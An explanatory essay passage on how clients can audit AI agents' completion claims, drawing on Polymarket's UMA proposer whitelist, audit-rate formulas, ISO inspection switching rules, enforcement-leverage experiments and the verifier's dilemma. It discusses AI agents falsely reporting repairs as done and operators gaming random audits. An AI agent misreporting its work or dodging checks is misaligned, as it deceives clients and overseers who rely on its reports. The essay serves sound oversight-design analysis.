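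Human experts face a similar temptation. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis discuss research on sellers whose work is hard to judge even after the sale, and who may therefore give buyers what they expect instead of what would serve them best. If a company asks an agent why orders fell in March and already suspects a price increase, an agent that blames the increase will probably get a good rating even if it is wrong.

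## What happened when a prediction market relied on proven reporters?

Polymarket is a prediction market, a site where people bet on questions such as whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. Each share in the right answer pays $1, and the rest pay nothing. Before anyone can collect, someone has to report what happened, and a false report sends the money to the wrong people. Anyone could make that report until September 2025, when Polymarket began to accept reports on many of its markets only from accounts with a good track record. Anyone could still object to a report.

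These reports are much like completion claims. If nobody challenges a claim, money is paid out based on it, and software runs many of the accounts that make the claims. Polymarket also kept its existing check when it introduced the list of trusted reporters, so the change helps show what a track record can add to a check.

### How Polymarket settles a bet

Polymarket holds its bets in blockchain programs, which can't look up outside facts such as who won an election. They rely on an *oracle*, a service that brings those facts onto the blockchain. PolymarketGuide's *Oracles*, part of an independent handbook, lists three that Polymarket uses: its own staff, the data service Chainlink, and UMA, a system whose token holders make the final decision on disputed facts.

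UMA runs an *optimistic oracle*, which accepts a bonded claim as true unless someone disputes it within a set time. The party that submits the claim is the *proposer*. Polymarket sends UMA a request for an answer as soon as it opens a market, even if the event is months away. Polymarket's *Resolution* describes what happens next:

1. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone has two hours to dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
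3. A first dispute starts a new round with a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, UMA's token holders debate the question for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours.
5. Whoever wins the dispute gets their own bond back plus half of the loser's.

A proposer who gives the right answer too early also loses the bond. Voters risk money too. In *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's, Devor (2026) explains that each token carries one vote and that voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to those on the winning side.

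In one market, traders bet on whether anyone would move bitcoin from wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's anonymous creator. The market went to final review in December 2026 after challengers disputed two "Yes" proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

Nearly every answer on Polymarket stands because nobody objected to it. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed the platform's history from blockchain records and counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. Votes are rarer still, because a first dispute only restarts the process. Polymarket told Devor that 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the previous 12 months.

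Silence is informative here because a wrong answer costs somebody money. Consider a dispute that reaches a vote. A challenger with no bet gains $375 by winning and loses $750 by losing, so the dispute is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is at least two-thirds. A trader who will also lose $10,000 if the answer stands should dispute it whenever the chance of winning, *q*, satisfies

> 10,375*q* − 750(1 − *q*) ≥ 0

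which means *q* is at least 7%. In a market with large bets on both sides, someone nearly always has a strong reason to check the answer.

### The accounts that were usually right

By the summer of 2025, proposers were submitting thousands of answers a month. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) attributes many wrong answers to newcomers who didn't understand the process. Other users sometimes encouraged a newcomer to propose, then disputed the answer for their own profit. UMA had tried educational material and pop-up warnings, but the problem continued.

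Bonds had not prevented wrong proposals either. UMA reports that proposers outside its later list were right only 85.8% of the time. If every error cost $750, these proposers lost an average of about $106 per proposal before any rewards. Anyone who understood those odds would not have made proposals, so most of the errors were probably honest mistakes, which penalties do little to prevent.

The errors rarely led to wrong payouts, because traders disputed them. But newcomers lost their bonds, winners waited days for their money, and hundreds of token holders spent time on questions with obvious answers.

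In *UMIP-189*, published on July 29, Poettcker (2025) proposed a new version of the oracle contract that would let Polymarket set the bond, the dispute window and the permitted proposers for each market. Disputes would still go to UMA's voters. The proposal passed on August 6, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). Enforcement began on September 5. Users who were not on the list of permitted proposers, known as the *whitelist*, could still ask a listed proposer to submit an answer.

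To qualify for the first list, an account needed at least 20 proposals in the previous three months, with more than 95% of them correct. UMA found 37 such accounts. Together they had made 96% of all proposals in that period, and 99.7% of their proposals were correct.

A few accounts were therefore already doing most of the reporting before the rule made this official. The number of people may be even smaller, since one person can run several accounts, but no public record connects the accounts to their owners. PolymarketGuide's *The Proposer Whitelist* says the initial list had 40 addresses and that employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, could join without meeting the accuracy test. It also suggests that many of the accounts are bots that report uncontentious results, such as sports scores.

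### What changed in the first month

UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) compares August, when anyone could propose, with September 5 to October 8. Incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%.

A fall of about this size is expected from the earlier accuracy figures. Out of every 10,000 proposals, the listed accounts made about 9,600 and got 29 wrong, while everyone else made 400 and got 57 wrong. If the listed accounts had made all 10,000 with their usual accuracy, there would have been 30 errors instead of 86, a reduction of 65%. Excluding the small group that made two-thirds of the mistakes could therefore explain nearly all of the list's effect, even if the remaining proposers became no more careful.

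The September result also supports the accuracy figures. UMA had chosen most of the accounts for their accuracy, then reported their accuracy over the same three months, so some may just have been lucky. If so, their later results should have been worse. The fall in errors suggests that their records predicted their later performance.

This is still a before-and-after comparison by the company that runs the system. Nobody assigned markets to the two arrangements at random, so a change in the questions could explain part of the fall. For example, the American football season starts in September and brings many markets whose results nobody disputes.

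UMA also has no separate record of what really happened. A proposal that nobody disputes becomes the official result, so an undisputed error counts as a correct answer, much as an unnoticed failure counts as a success in agents' ratings. If traders catch 90% of wrong answers, the listed accounts' true error rate is about 0.33%, close to the published 0.3%. If traders catch only half, it is 0.6%. Traders probably catch almost every error in a market worth millions, but they have little reason to check one worth a few hundred dollars.

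This could also distort the comparison over time. If traders checked less because they trusted the listed proposers, disputes would fall and measured accuracy would rise even if the answers had not improved. There is no evidence that this happened, but UMA's two measures could not detect it. To find out, someone would have to compare a random sample of undisputed answers with outside sources.

It is also hard to tell which markets used the list. Polymarket decides this for each market, and still tells users in its guide that anyone can propose an outcome. Nechepurenko warns that the current list does not prove who was allowed to propose outcomes in the past.

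### Getting on the list

UMA soon relaxed the entry rule to settle more kinds of markets quickly. From October, an account needed only five proposals in the previous six months, with an accuracy of at least 95%. The list grew from 37 accounts to 156, and to 177 in November.

Getting four out of five right is only 80%, so an account with five proposals must get all of them right. If a proposer's answers are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the chance of qualifying is 0.8⁵, or 33%. On 20 proposals, where one error still leaves an accuracy of 95%, the chance is

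> 0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ = 0.07

The rule's exact wording makes a large difference to a proposer's chance of qualifying, which the table shows for each version. UMA's current guidelines, *Default Proposer Whitelist*, require accuracy *greater than* 95%, as the first rule did. Getting 19 out of 20 right is exactly 95%, so a proposer with 20 answers must get all of them right to qualify.

| True accuracy | 5 of 5 right | At least 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
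|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 39% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 74% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 98% | 82% |

A record of five proposals barely separates good proposers from mediocre ones, because even five correct answers can't rule out an error rate of 45%. Requiring twenty proposals excludes most poor proposers, but if no errors are allowed, it also excludes nearly a fifth of those who are right 99% of the time.

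An operator could also try several accounts. With three accounts at 80% accuracy, the chance that at least one qualifies is 70%. But bonds make this expensive, since five proposals at that accuracy will on average include one error and cost $750. ERC-8004 ratings, by comparison, cost almost nothing to fake.

An account can qualify much more easily by choosing easy questions. Anyone can report the score of a finished football match, and five correct scores would qualify an account to report on whether a ceasefire has held. PolymarketGuide's *Criticisms* objects to the first list on similar grounds, arguing that a sports bot should not answer questions outside its specialty.

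Some accounts may not check the facts. A bot can see another proposer's answer before the blockchain processes it, copy it, and get the copy processed first. According to its guidelines, UMA removes proposers who time their answers this way. Without that rule, a bot could build an excellent record while contributing no independent evidence.

The list also makes it hard for new proposers to start, because they have to build a record on markets that don't use the list. Risk Labs can change the guidelines at its discretion. Critics have complained that the original three-month window excluded experienced proposers who had been less active recently, and that several known bad actors got onto the first list.

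UMA can tolerate a weak entry test because it doesn't rely on the list alone. The test would be too risky if nobody could dispute answers, but a trader can dispute a bad proposer's first wrong answer, and the proposer then loses $750. UMA also reviews accuracy every month, so an account that gets five answers right and then one wrong will drop to 83% and lose its place.

### When the wording is the problem

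Disputes rose sharply in 2026 despite the list. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration that year by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

Polymarket was growing quickly, so this doesn't show that proposers had become less accurate. *Strange Judges*, an essay on these disputes, puts the platform's trading in the first quarter of 2026 at $26.2 billion, 90% more than in the previous quarter.

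Many of the largest disputes were about what the question meant. In 2025, traders in a market with more than $200 million in volume argued over whether the dark jacket and trousers that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy wore to a NATO summit were a suit. The voters decided they were not. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes how a market on peace between the United States and Iran stalled in June 2026 because the rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities and the two countries had reached an interim agreement. A proposer with a perfect record would not have known the right answer to either question, because the rules had not settled it.

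Critics of the list had argued that Polymarket should write clearer rules instead of restricting proposers. Polymarket does sometimes clarify a question after betting has begun. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators across 185,550 questions. Most arrived after the request to UMA but before the first proposal, so proposers could take them into account, but they came too late for people who had already bet.

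A late clarification can decide who gets paid. Polymarket ran a market, which The Defiant values at $85 million, on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin in May. After a dispute, UMA's voters upheld "No". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who complained that UMA must follow the rules as Polymarket writes them, and that Polymarket had changed them.

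### Voters with bets of their own

Few voters settle these disputes, and many of them also place bets. Nicole and Pogkas report in Bloomberg's *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions* that nine wallets hold enough tokens to sway or determine the results. Dina says they hold half of the voting power. According to Chepkova, The Wall Street Journal found that the ten largest wallets had more than half of the voting power in most disputes. The newspaper also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, and found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the answer.

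Devor found such conflicts more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a vote, 36 had voters with active bets on the result, and those voters all supported the side they had bet on. The two investigations probably used different methods to match voters with bettors, which may explain much of the gap.

Voting in line with a bet can be honest. Someone who believes that Trump and Xi didn't speak would naturally bet "No" and vote "No". But nobody can tell an honest vote like this from one meant to protect the bet.

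UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes were too small to affect any result. Polymarket replied that voters lose part of their stake if they vote incorrectly, which discourages them from supporting a false answer. The voting group UMA.rocks removed one voter, known as Scout, over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to voting on markets while holding bets in them, but argued that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

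Scout is partly right, since people who follow an event closely enough to judge it well often want to bet on it. Polymarket's reply is less convincing. Voters lose money for being in the minority even if the majority is wrong, so they do best by voting the way they expect others to vote. The penalty also depends on how many tokens a voter has staked, not on the size of the voter's bet, so the winnings from a large enough bet can exceed it.

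The Trump–Xi market illustrates both problems. Trump had told reporters that the two leaders had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation in March. Near the end of the month, a voter with about 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" on Discord, the chat service where voters debate. The market's odds for "Yes" rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news of a conversation. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting that the leaders had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled as "No". Some may have found Polymarket's reasoning persuasive, but switching was also the best way to avoid a penalty.

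UMA's designers wanted control of the vote to cost more than anyone could gain from it. In May 2026, all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million, so buying half would have cost more than $23 million, because the purchases would have pushed the price up. An attacker would profit only from their own bets, which would be a small part of the hundreds of millions of dollars traded in the largest markets. But existing large holders don't have to buy more tokens, and they might need only a few allies to win a close vote.

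Some disputes end outside the voting system. Polymarket once publicly disagreed with a UMA vote and refunded traders. Its newer platform for US customers doesn't use UMA votes, and Polymarket's competitor Kalshi settles every market itself. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

### Random juries

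In Kleros, another blockchain arbitration system, large token holders are less certain to control a ruling. People stake tokens to become eligible as jurors, and a program draws a small panel at random, with better odds for those who stake more. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and the others lose part of their stake. The losing side can appeal to a larger panel.

If one party holds 10% of the stake, its chance of getting at least two of the three seats on a panel is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. It also can't influence the market by announcing its vote in advance, because it doesn't know whether it will have one. Opening more accounts doesn't help, since the odds depend on its total stake.

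Random selection would do less about the concentration that Bloomberg found. If nine wallets held half of the stake and acted together, they would control half of the panels. A juror may still have a bet on the case, and jurors still do best by guessing what the others will say.

### Language models as reporters and judges

A language model could propose answers or settle disputes without holding any bets. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested how well models propose answers, using 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B received the same search results for each question.

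The best single model was right 82.42% of the time. Combining the three models' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy only to 83.43%, because the models often made the same mistakes. Letting them debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, lower than any model alone. Kota attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading models that had been right.

Agreement between the models was more useful. All three gave the same answer with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and 97.87% of those answers were correct. On the rest, the combined answer was correct about 71% of the time. Kota suggests automatically settling the questions on which all three confidently agree and sending the others to people.

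Even on the easier group, the models made errors more often than UMA's listed proposers, whose reported accuracy is 99.7%. But the comparison is unfair to Kota's models because they had to answer every question, while human and automated proposers can choose which questions to answer and wait until the result is clear. The three models were also cheap or old, and current ones may do much better. Kota reports that UMA's own experimental bot answered correctly about 90% of the time, at a cost of roughly half a cent per answer.

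Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested models as judges on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 232 of them, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well, while an OpenAI model with web search matched it in 71.43%.

This measures agreement with the official result, which may be wrong. A model that copied the voters' biases would score well. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the decision, but a model with web access could have come across the outcome anyway. The 259 markets also include any that ended after a single dispute, where a second proposal stood without a vote. Some of those disputes were probably easy to settle.

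The models were poor at predicting which markets people would dispute. In a test with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model, given each market's rules, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from later events and conflicting reports, which nobody can foresee from the rules.

Polymarket has kept UMA's basic process in Protocol V2, the late-2026 version of its market contracts. Proposers still submit answers, and others can still dispute them. OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits blockchain software, describes a UMA-owned contract that connects the new markets to UMA's managed oracle. The changes OpenZeppelin reviewed are mostly administrative, such as allowing a request to be paused before anyone has proposed an answer and automatically sending the final result to Polymarket.

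### What carries over to completion claims

UMA's list could reduce errors so much because a few occasional proposers made most of them. A marketplace for AI agents would benefit similarly if a small group of bad agents made most of the false completion claims. It would benefit much less if false claims were common among all agents. In OverclaimBench, even the most honest model misled the reader in more than a third of its runs. A list of approved accounts also wouldn't remove a fault that agents share because they run on the same model.

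The right to dispute is harder to copy for AI agents. Anyone can find out who won a match, but only the company and its agent can see the order database. Every Polymarket bet also has someone who loses money if a false answer stands. When an agent falsely reports a repair, usually only the client loses, and the client may not know anything is wrong.

A marketplace could pay outsiders to look for false claims, but the rewards on small jobs would be small. Suppose an agent posts a $20 bond on a $20 repair, and a successful challenger receives half the bond. If an inspection costs $1, inspectors break even only if at least one claim in ten is false. An agent that made false claims 2% of the time would attract no inspectors, and those claims would still reach its clients. Inspectors would also need access to the company's data, which many companies would refuse.

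A two-hour dispute window suits an election result better than a repair, which may fail weeks later. A longer window would allow more of these failures to be disputed, but it would also hold the agent's bond for longer and delay its payment.

Agents' work can lead to disputes much like those over suits and permanent peace. The instruction "Fix the duplicate orders" doesn't specify whether two orders from the same customer a minute apart are duplicates, and an agent's excellent record is no help in deciding. The company can reduce the risk by agreeing on a test before the work starts, but it also needs to choose who will settle any remaining disagreement. If a marketplace left this to a vote of its largest token holders, some voters might well be operators who sell repairs, and they would be judging their competitors or themselves.

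## How far can a good record reduce checking?

Polymarket uses track records to decide who may report a result, but lets anyone object. A client that hires AI agents can instead use track records to set the *audit rate*, the share of completion claims that the client independently checks. The client might check every job from a new agent and one job in twenty from a proven one. How low the rate can go depends on what the checks are for. A check can prevent the loss from one false claim, discourage an operator from making others, or reveal that a reliable agent has changed.

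### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a false "Fixed" costs the company $200 if nobody catches it, and a $5 check catches 80% of false claims. That detection rate is optimistic for large coding projects but reasonable for a database query. If *f* is the share of the agent's completion claims that are false, *H* the harm from each, *d* the detection rate and *c* the price of a check, then checking a job saves money when

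> *f* × *H* × *d* > *c*

If 5% of the agent's claims are false, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × $200 × 0.8 = $8, which is more than the $5 it costs. At 2%, it prevents an average loss of only $3.20, so the company would do better to skip it. The break-even rate is about 3.1%.

A good record can therefore justify skipping checks on small jobs. To be 95% sure that the rate of false claims is below 3.1%, the company would need about 95 clean jobs if its check caught them all. Because the check misses a fifth of them, the company needs about 120.

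The same reasoning fails for expensive mistakes. If a false claim could hide the loss of data worth $50,000, the break-even rate is one false claim in 8,000, and the company would need about 30,000 clean checks to show that the agent's rate was lower. Few companies will ever have that many, so they should keep checking these jobs however good the record is.

If a check wrongly rejects 5% of good work, and each mistake takes $20 of an engineer's time to sort out, false alarms add about $1 to the price of the check, bringing it to about $6.

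This calculation implies that the company should check either all jobs of a given kind or none. Checking a fraction makes sense only if the checks do more than catch false claims about the jobs checked.

### How much checking deters a false claim

One further benefit is deterrence. It applies only to someone who responds to penalties, which in practice means the agent's operator. Suppose the operator can skip the work and report it as done. It gains *g* if nobody catches the false claim and loses *L* if a check exposes it. With an audit rate of *a*, a check exposes the claim with probability *ad*, so lying doesn't pay if

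> (1 − *ad*)*g* ≤ *adL*, or equivalently *a* ≥ *g* ÷ (*d*(*g* + *L*))

If the operator gains $50 when a false claim is missed and loses $450 when it is caught, and an audit catches 80% of false claims, the company has to audit at least one in eight jobs.

A good reputation raises *L*, the operator's possible loss, because *L* includes future business as well as any stake. If *L* rises to $4,950, auditing 1.25% of jobs is enough. But an operator that plans to close next month may have only a $50 stake to lose, and then the company would have to audit 62.5%. Larger jobs can also require more checking. If the operator could gain $500 from one job and still had only $450 to lose, the company would need a two-thirds chance of checking that job.

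*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) suggests, as an idea for future work, that the audit rate could fall toward zero for agents with a reputation for truthful reasoning, because fear of losing that reputation would keep them honest. Under the formula, the required rate approaches zero only if the possible loss grows without limit. With no audits at all, the operator risks being caught only if clients happen to discover the failure themselves.

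### How long a change goes unnoticed

Checks also show whether the agent is still as good as its record. Suppose an agent with a perfect record begins to make false claims on 20% of its jobs, perhaps because its operator switched to a cheaper model. The company audits 5% of jobs. On any given job, the chance that the agent makes a false claim and the company catches it is

> 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.008

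The company therefore catches its first false claim after an average of 1 ÷ 0.008 = 125 jobs. By then the agent has made about 25 false claims, and the 24 that got through have cost the company $4,800. There is a one-in-twenty chance that the first catch takes more than 370 jobs.

An agent makes an average of 1 ÷ (*ad*) false claims by the time the company first catches one. This average doesn't depend on how often the agent fails, because an agent that fails more often does its damage faster but is also caught sooner. The table shows the average at different audit rates.

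| Audit rate | Average jobs until the first catch | False claims by then | Cost of checks per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1.25 | $5,000 |
| 20% | 31 | 6 | $1,000 |
| 5% | 125 | 25 | $250 |
| 1% | 625 | 125 | $50 |
| 0% | Never | No limit | $0 |

The company can choose a rate by comparing the last two columns. Suppose a good agent turns bad once in every *N* jobs on average, and the company replaces it after the first catch. Audits cost *ac* per job, and undetected failures cost roughly *H* ÷ (*Nad*) per job. The total is lowest when

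> *a* = √(*H* ÷ (*Ncd*))

If a bad job does $200 of harm and a $5 check catches 80% of bad jobs, the best audit rate is 5% for an agent that turns bad once in 20,000 jobs and about 16% for one that turns bad once in 2,000. The best rate is proportional to the square root of how often the agent turns bad, so an agent has to be four times as stable to justify half as many checks, and the rate reaches zero only if the agent never turns bad.

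No record can establish that an agent will never change. A client can audit more heavily after an announced update, but it always needs some minimum level of auditing to detect unannounced changes. It should choose the jobs to audit at random, so that an operator can't do those carefully and neglect the rest. The minimum also catches some failures that would otherwise be recorded as successes.

### How factories relax inspection

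Manufacturers have used records to decide how much to inspect for decades. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the rules, most recently in *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). A buyer inspects a random sample from each batch of goods, called a lot, and accepts or refuses the whole lot based on the result. The buyer starts with normal inspection, then makes it stricter or more relaxed depending on the results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the thresholds for switching between levels.

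| Current inspection | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Buyer refuses 2 lots out of 5 or fewer in a row | Tightened inspection |
| Normal | Supplier's running score reaches 30 | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | Buyer refuses 1 lot | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | Buyer accepts 5 lots in a row | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | Buyer refuses 5 lots | Stop inspecting and wait for the supplier to improve |

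Under these rules, a supplier earns reduced inspection slowly and loses it after a single refused lot. The same approach suits AI agents, because when few claims are audited, catching a false one probably means that others were missed.

The 2026 edition adds a way to move to *skip-lot* inspection, in which the buyer accepts some lots without inspecting them. To qualify, the supplier needs both a good record and a satisfactory quality system of its own. An older part of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), explains that the buyer decides at random, with a set probability, whether to inspect each lot, so the supplier can't know in advance which lots the buyer will skip.

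Two other rules would be useful for agents. The standard applies separately to each producer and each production process, so a company following it would treat a new model version as a new process and return to normal inspection. The previous edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), also gives buyers the right to inspect every item for critical faults. A company could do the same for any job that might delete data.

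The comparison has limits. Some of the standard's tables assume that faults occur randomly and independently, but copies of one model tend to fail together. The buyer is also supposed to form lots from items of one type made under uniform conditions, and an agent's repairs vary more than a factory's bolts.

### Audits that depend on past behavior

Factory rules mainly protect buyers against processes that drift. Economists have studied what happens when the inspected party plans around the rules. Winston Harrington proposed a model in 1988 to explain why firms often obey environmental regulations even though inspections are rare and fines are low. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) explains the model and tests it in a laboratory.

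The regulator divides firms into a good group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and a bad group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. When it catches a firm in the good group breaking the rules, it moves the firm to the bad group. When it finds a firm in the bad group complying, it may move the firm back.

In one version of the experiment, complying costs a firm 200 per round. Firms in the bad group face a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so the expected fine is 150, which is less than the cost of complying. But a firm that passes inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the good group. Each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so a firm in the bad group that complies until its release expects to pay about 877 in total, compared with 1,500 for a firm that never complies. The prospect of lighter inspection makes firms comply when the fine alone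 would not, an effect economists call *enforcement leverage*.

However, the leverage works on the firms with bad records. In the good group, the chance of inspection is 20% and the fine is 50, so the expected fine is only 10. A firm does best to break the rules in the good group, comply after the regulator catches it and moves it to the bad group, and break them again as soon as it returns. The model predicts violations 69% of the time in the long run. The threat of being moved to the bad group can't keep a firm always honest either, because a firm that always complies pays 200 per round in both groups and loses nothing by moving.

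Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of firms. At these settings, students broke the rules in 89% of their decisions in the good group and 37% in the bad group. When the chance of returning to the good group was 10% instead of 90%, violations in the bad group rose to 49%. The model predicts a sharper response, with nobody in the bad group violating at 90% and everybody violating at 10%. Still, most students with a good record took advantage of it.

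A client could make the same mistake by reducing both audits and penalties for agents with good records. The audit rate for these agents still has to satisfy the deterrence formula, and the loss after a false claim must be large enough that some audit rate can deter it. In the experiment, no inspection rate in the good group would have made complying cheaper than risking the fine of 50. Closer inspection deters an honest operator only if the operator also loses something by it, such as clients or fees.

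There is less evidence from real regulators. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American paper mills in which firms faced more frequent inspections for three to six months after a violation, and a Canadian study in which inspections reduced later violations slightly. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's theoretical result may not hold if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs them. The same problem may arise with AI agents, because clients seldom know what careful work costs an agent's operator.

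Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) adds a third group. Tax authorities audit a small first group fairly often and a large second group rarely. Cheats caught in the first group move to the second, and those caught in the second move permanently to a third, where the authorities audit them every time. People in the second group have so much to lose that even rare audits keep them honest, and in theory the authorities can reduce evasion to almost nothing on a fixed budget.

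Cason and Gangadharan point out that this depends on perfect audits. If audits sometimes condemn honest firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. AI agents would reach it quickly. With a 5% audit rate and a check that wrongly rejects 2% of good work, an honest agent suffers its first false alarm after 1,000 jobs on average, which a popular agent could complete in an hour. Agents also make honest mistakes, so any workable scheme needs a way for agents to leave that group.

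Auditors can check past work as well as future work. In an experiment by Alm and colleagues that Cason and Gangadharan describe, people who faced extra audits only in future periods cheated until an audit caught them and then reported honestly for two periods. People were more honest when the extra audits covered their past periods instead. Regulators can't measure last year's smoke, but a company can often check an agent's old logs, files and backups. After one false claim, it could recheck the agent's previous hundred jobs and find some of the failures that its infrequent audits had missed.

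### Why checkers stop checking

All of these schemes rely on someone to audit properly. Blockchain researchers noticed early that the people responsible for checking may have good reason not to. Ethereum's miners, who once competed to add the next block of transactions, were supposed to verify the blocks that others had added. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) describes how verification earned a miner nothing and delayed work on the next block. A miner who skipped it risked building on an invalid block and losing the reward, but only if other miners had done their checks.

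Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the *verifier's dilemma*. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) blame it for temporarily disrupting the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

A good record makes the dilemma worse, because an engineer who has approved 200 sound repairs in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. *It Takes Two* (2024) argues that ordinary penalties can therefore reduce cheating but never eliminate it. If everyone were honest, nobody would bother to check, and cheating would become worthwhile again.

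Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, Truebit, pays outsiders to find errors in computations. It doesn't pay them for every check, because a checker could then collect the money without looking. But checkers would lose interest if they didn't expect to find any errors, so at random times Truebit requires the party doing the computation to submit a wrong answer. It pays that party for a wrong answer and penalizes it for a correct one.

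A marketplace for repair agents could calculate how many false claims to plant. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80% of false claims, and each one found earns the checker $100. Checkers then break even when 6.25% of claims are false. If the agents make false claims on only 1% of jobs, the marketplace has to plant them on about another 5% for checkers to break even. It can also continuously measure the detection rate, because it knows how many planted claims the checkers missed.

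Teutsch and Reitwießner call the planted errors Truebit's "Achilles' heel". Large rewards tempt people to find out which errors are planted without checking the work, so the timing has to look random, and whoever submits a planted error needs a reason to keep it secret. In *It Takes Two*, planting errors works well for checkers who are "honest-but-lazy", as long as the expected reward covers the cost of checking. It offers less protection against a checker who works with the agent's operator, since the operator can reveal which errors it was told to make.

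### Who hires the checker

A checker may also look carefully and then lie. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed how much a checker's honesty can depend on who pays. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying an average of 24,000, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements.

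Reputation operated in this market, but it rewarded the wrong conduct. An auditor with a name for leniency could expect more business.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The changes lasted two years and had four parts:

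- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose results matched the repeat measurements earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old arrangement, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at a sample of the other factories. Auditors there had reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that only 56% were. About 29% of all readings were falsely reported as legal. For soot and other particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

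Under the new arrangement, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining. The factories also responded, cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. They had reason to take accurate reports seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

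The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, and higher pay alone would still allow bribes.

Checking software is very different from auditing smoke emissions, but the same conflict of interest arises when an agent's owner chooses the validator, as in ERC-8004. A marketplace could instead assign validators at random and pay them from a common fund. Rechecking their work need not cost much. If a client audits 5% of repairs and a second checker repeats a fifth of those audits, only 1% of repairs are checked twice.

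### Recording how strictly others checked past work

An audit rate based on an agent's record should also depend on how strong the earlier checks were. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a system for marketplaces of software agents that records the agent, task, outcome and date of each job, along with the type and strength of the check. Expert review by someone trying to break the work ranks as stronger than automated tests, which rank as stronger than scanning the code without running it. A separate field records later disputes and reversals.

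The system groups these entries into *reputation cards*, one for each kind of work, and gives more weight to recent jobs and stronger checks. A set of rules called the policy engine then uses the relevant card to determine which agent gets a job, how much stake to require, what data the agent may access and how strictly to check the result.

In the proposal's example, a client needs a security audit of a program that holds $10 million. The first agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate under automated tests, plus ten security tasks that only an automated scanner checked. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks but has an 85% success rate on 30 security audits that experts reviewed. The policy engine leaves out the debugging work and ranks the second agent higher, although an overall score would favor the first.

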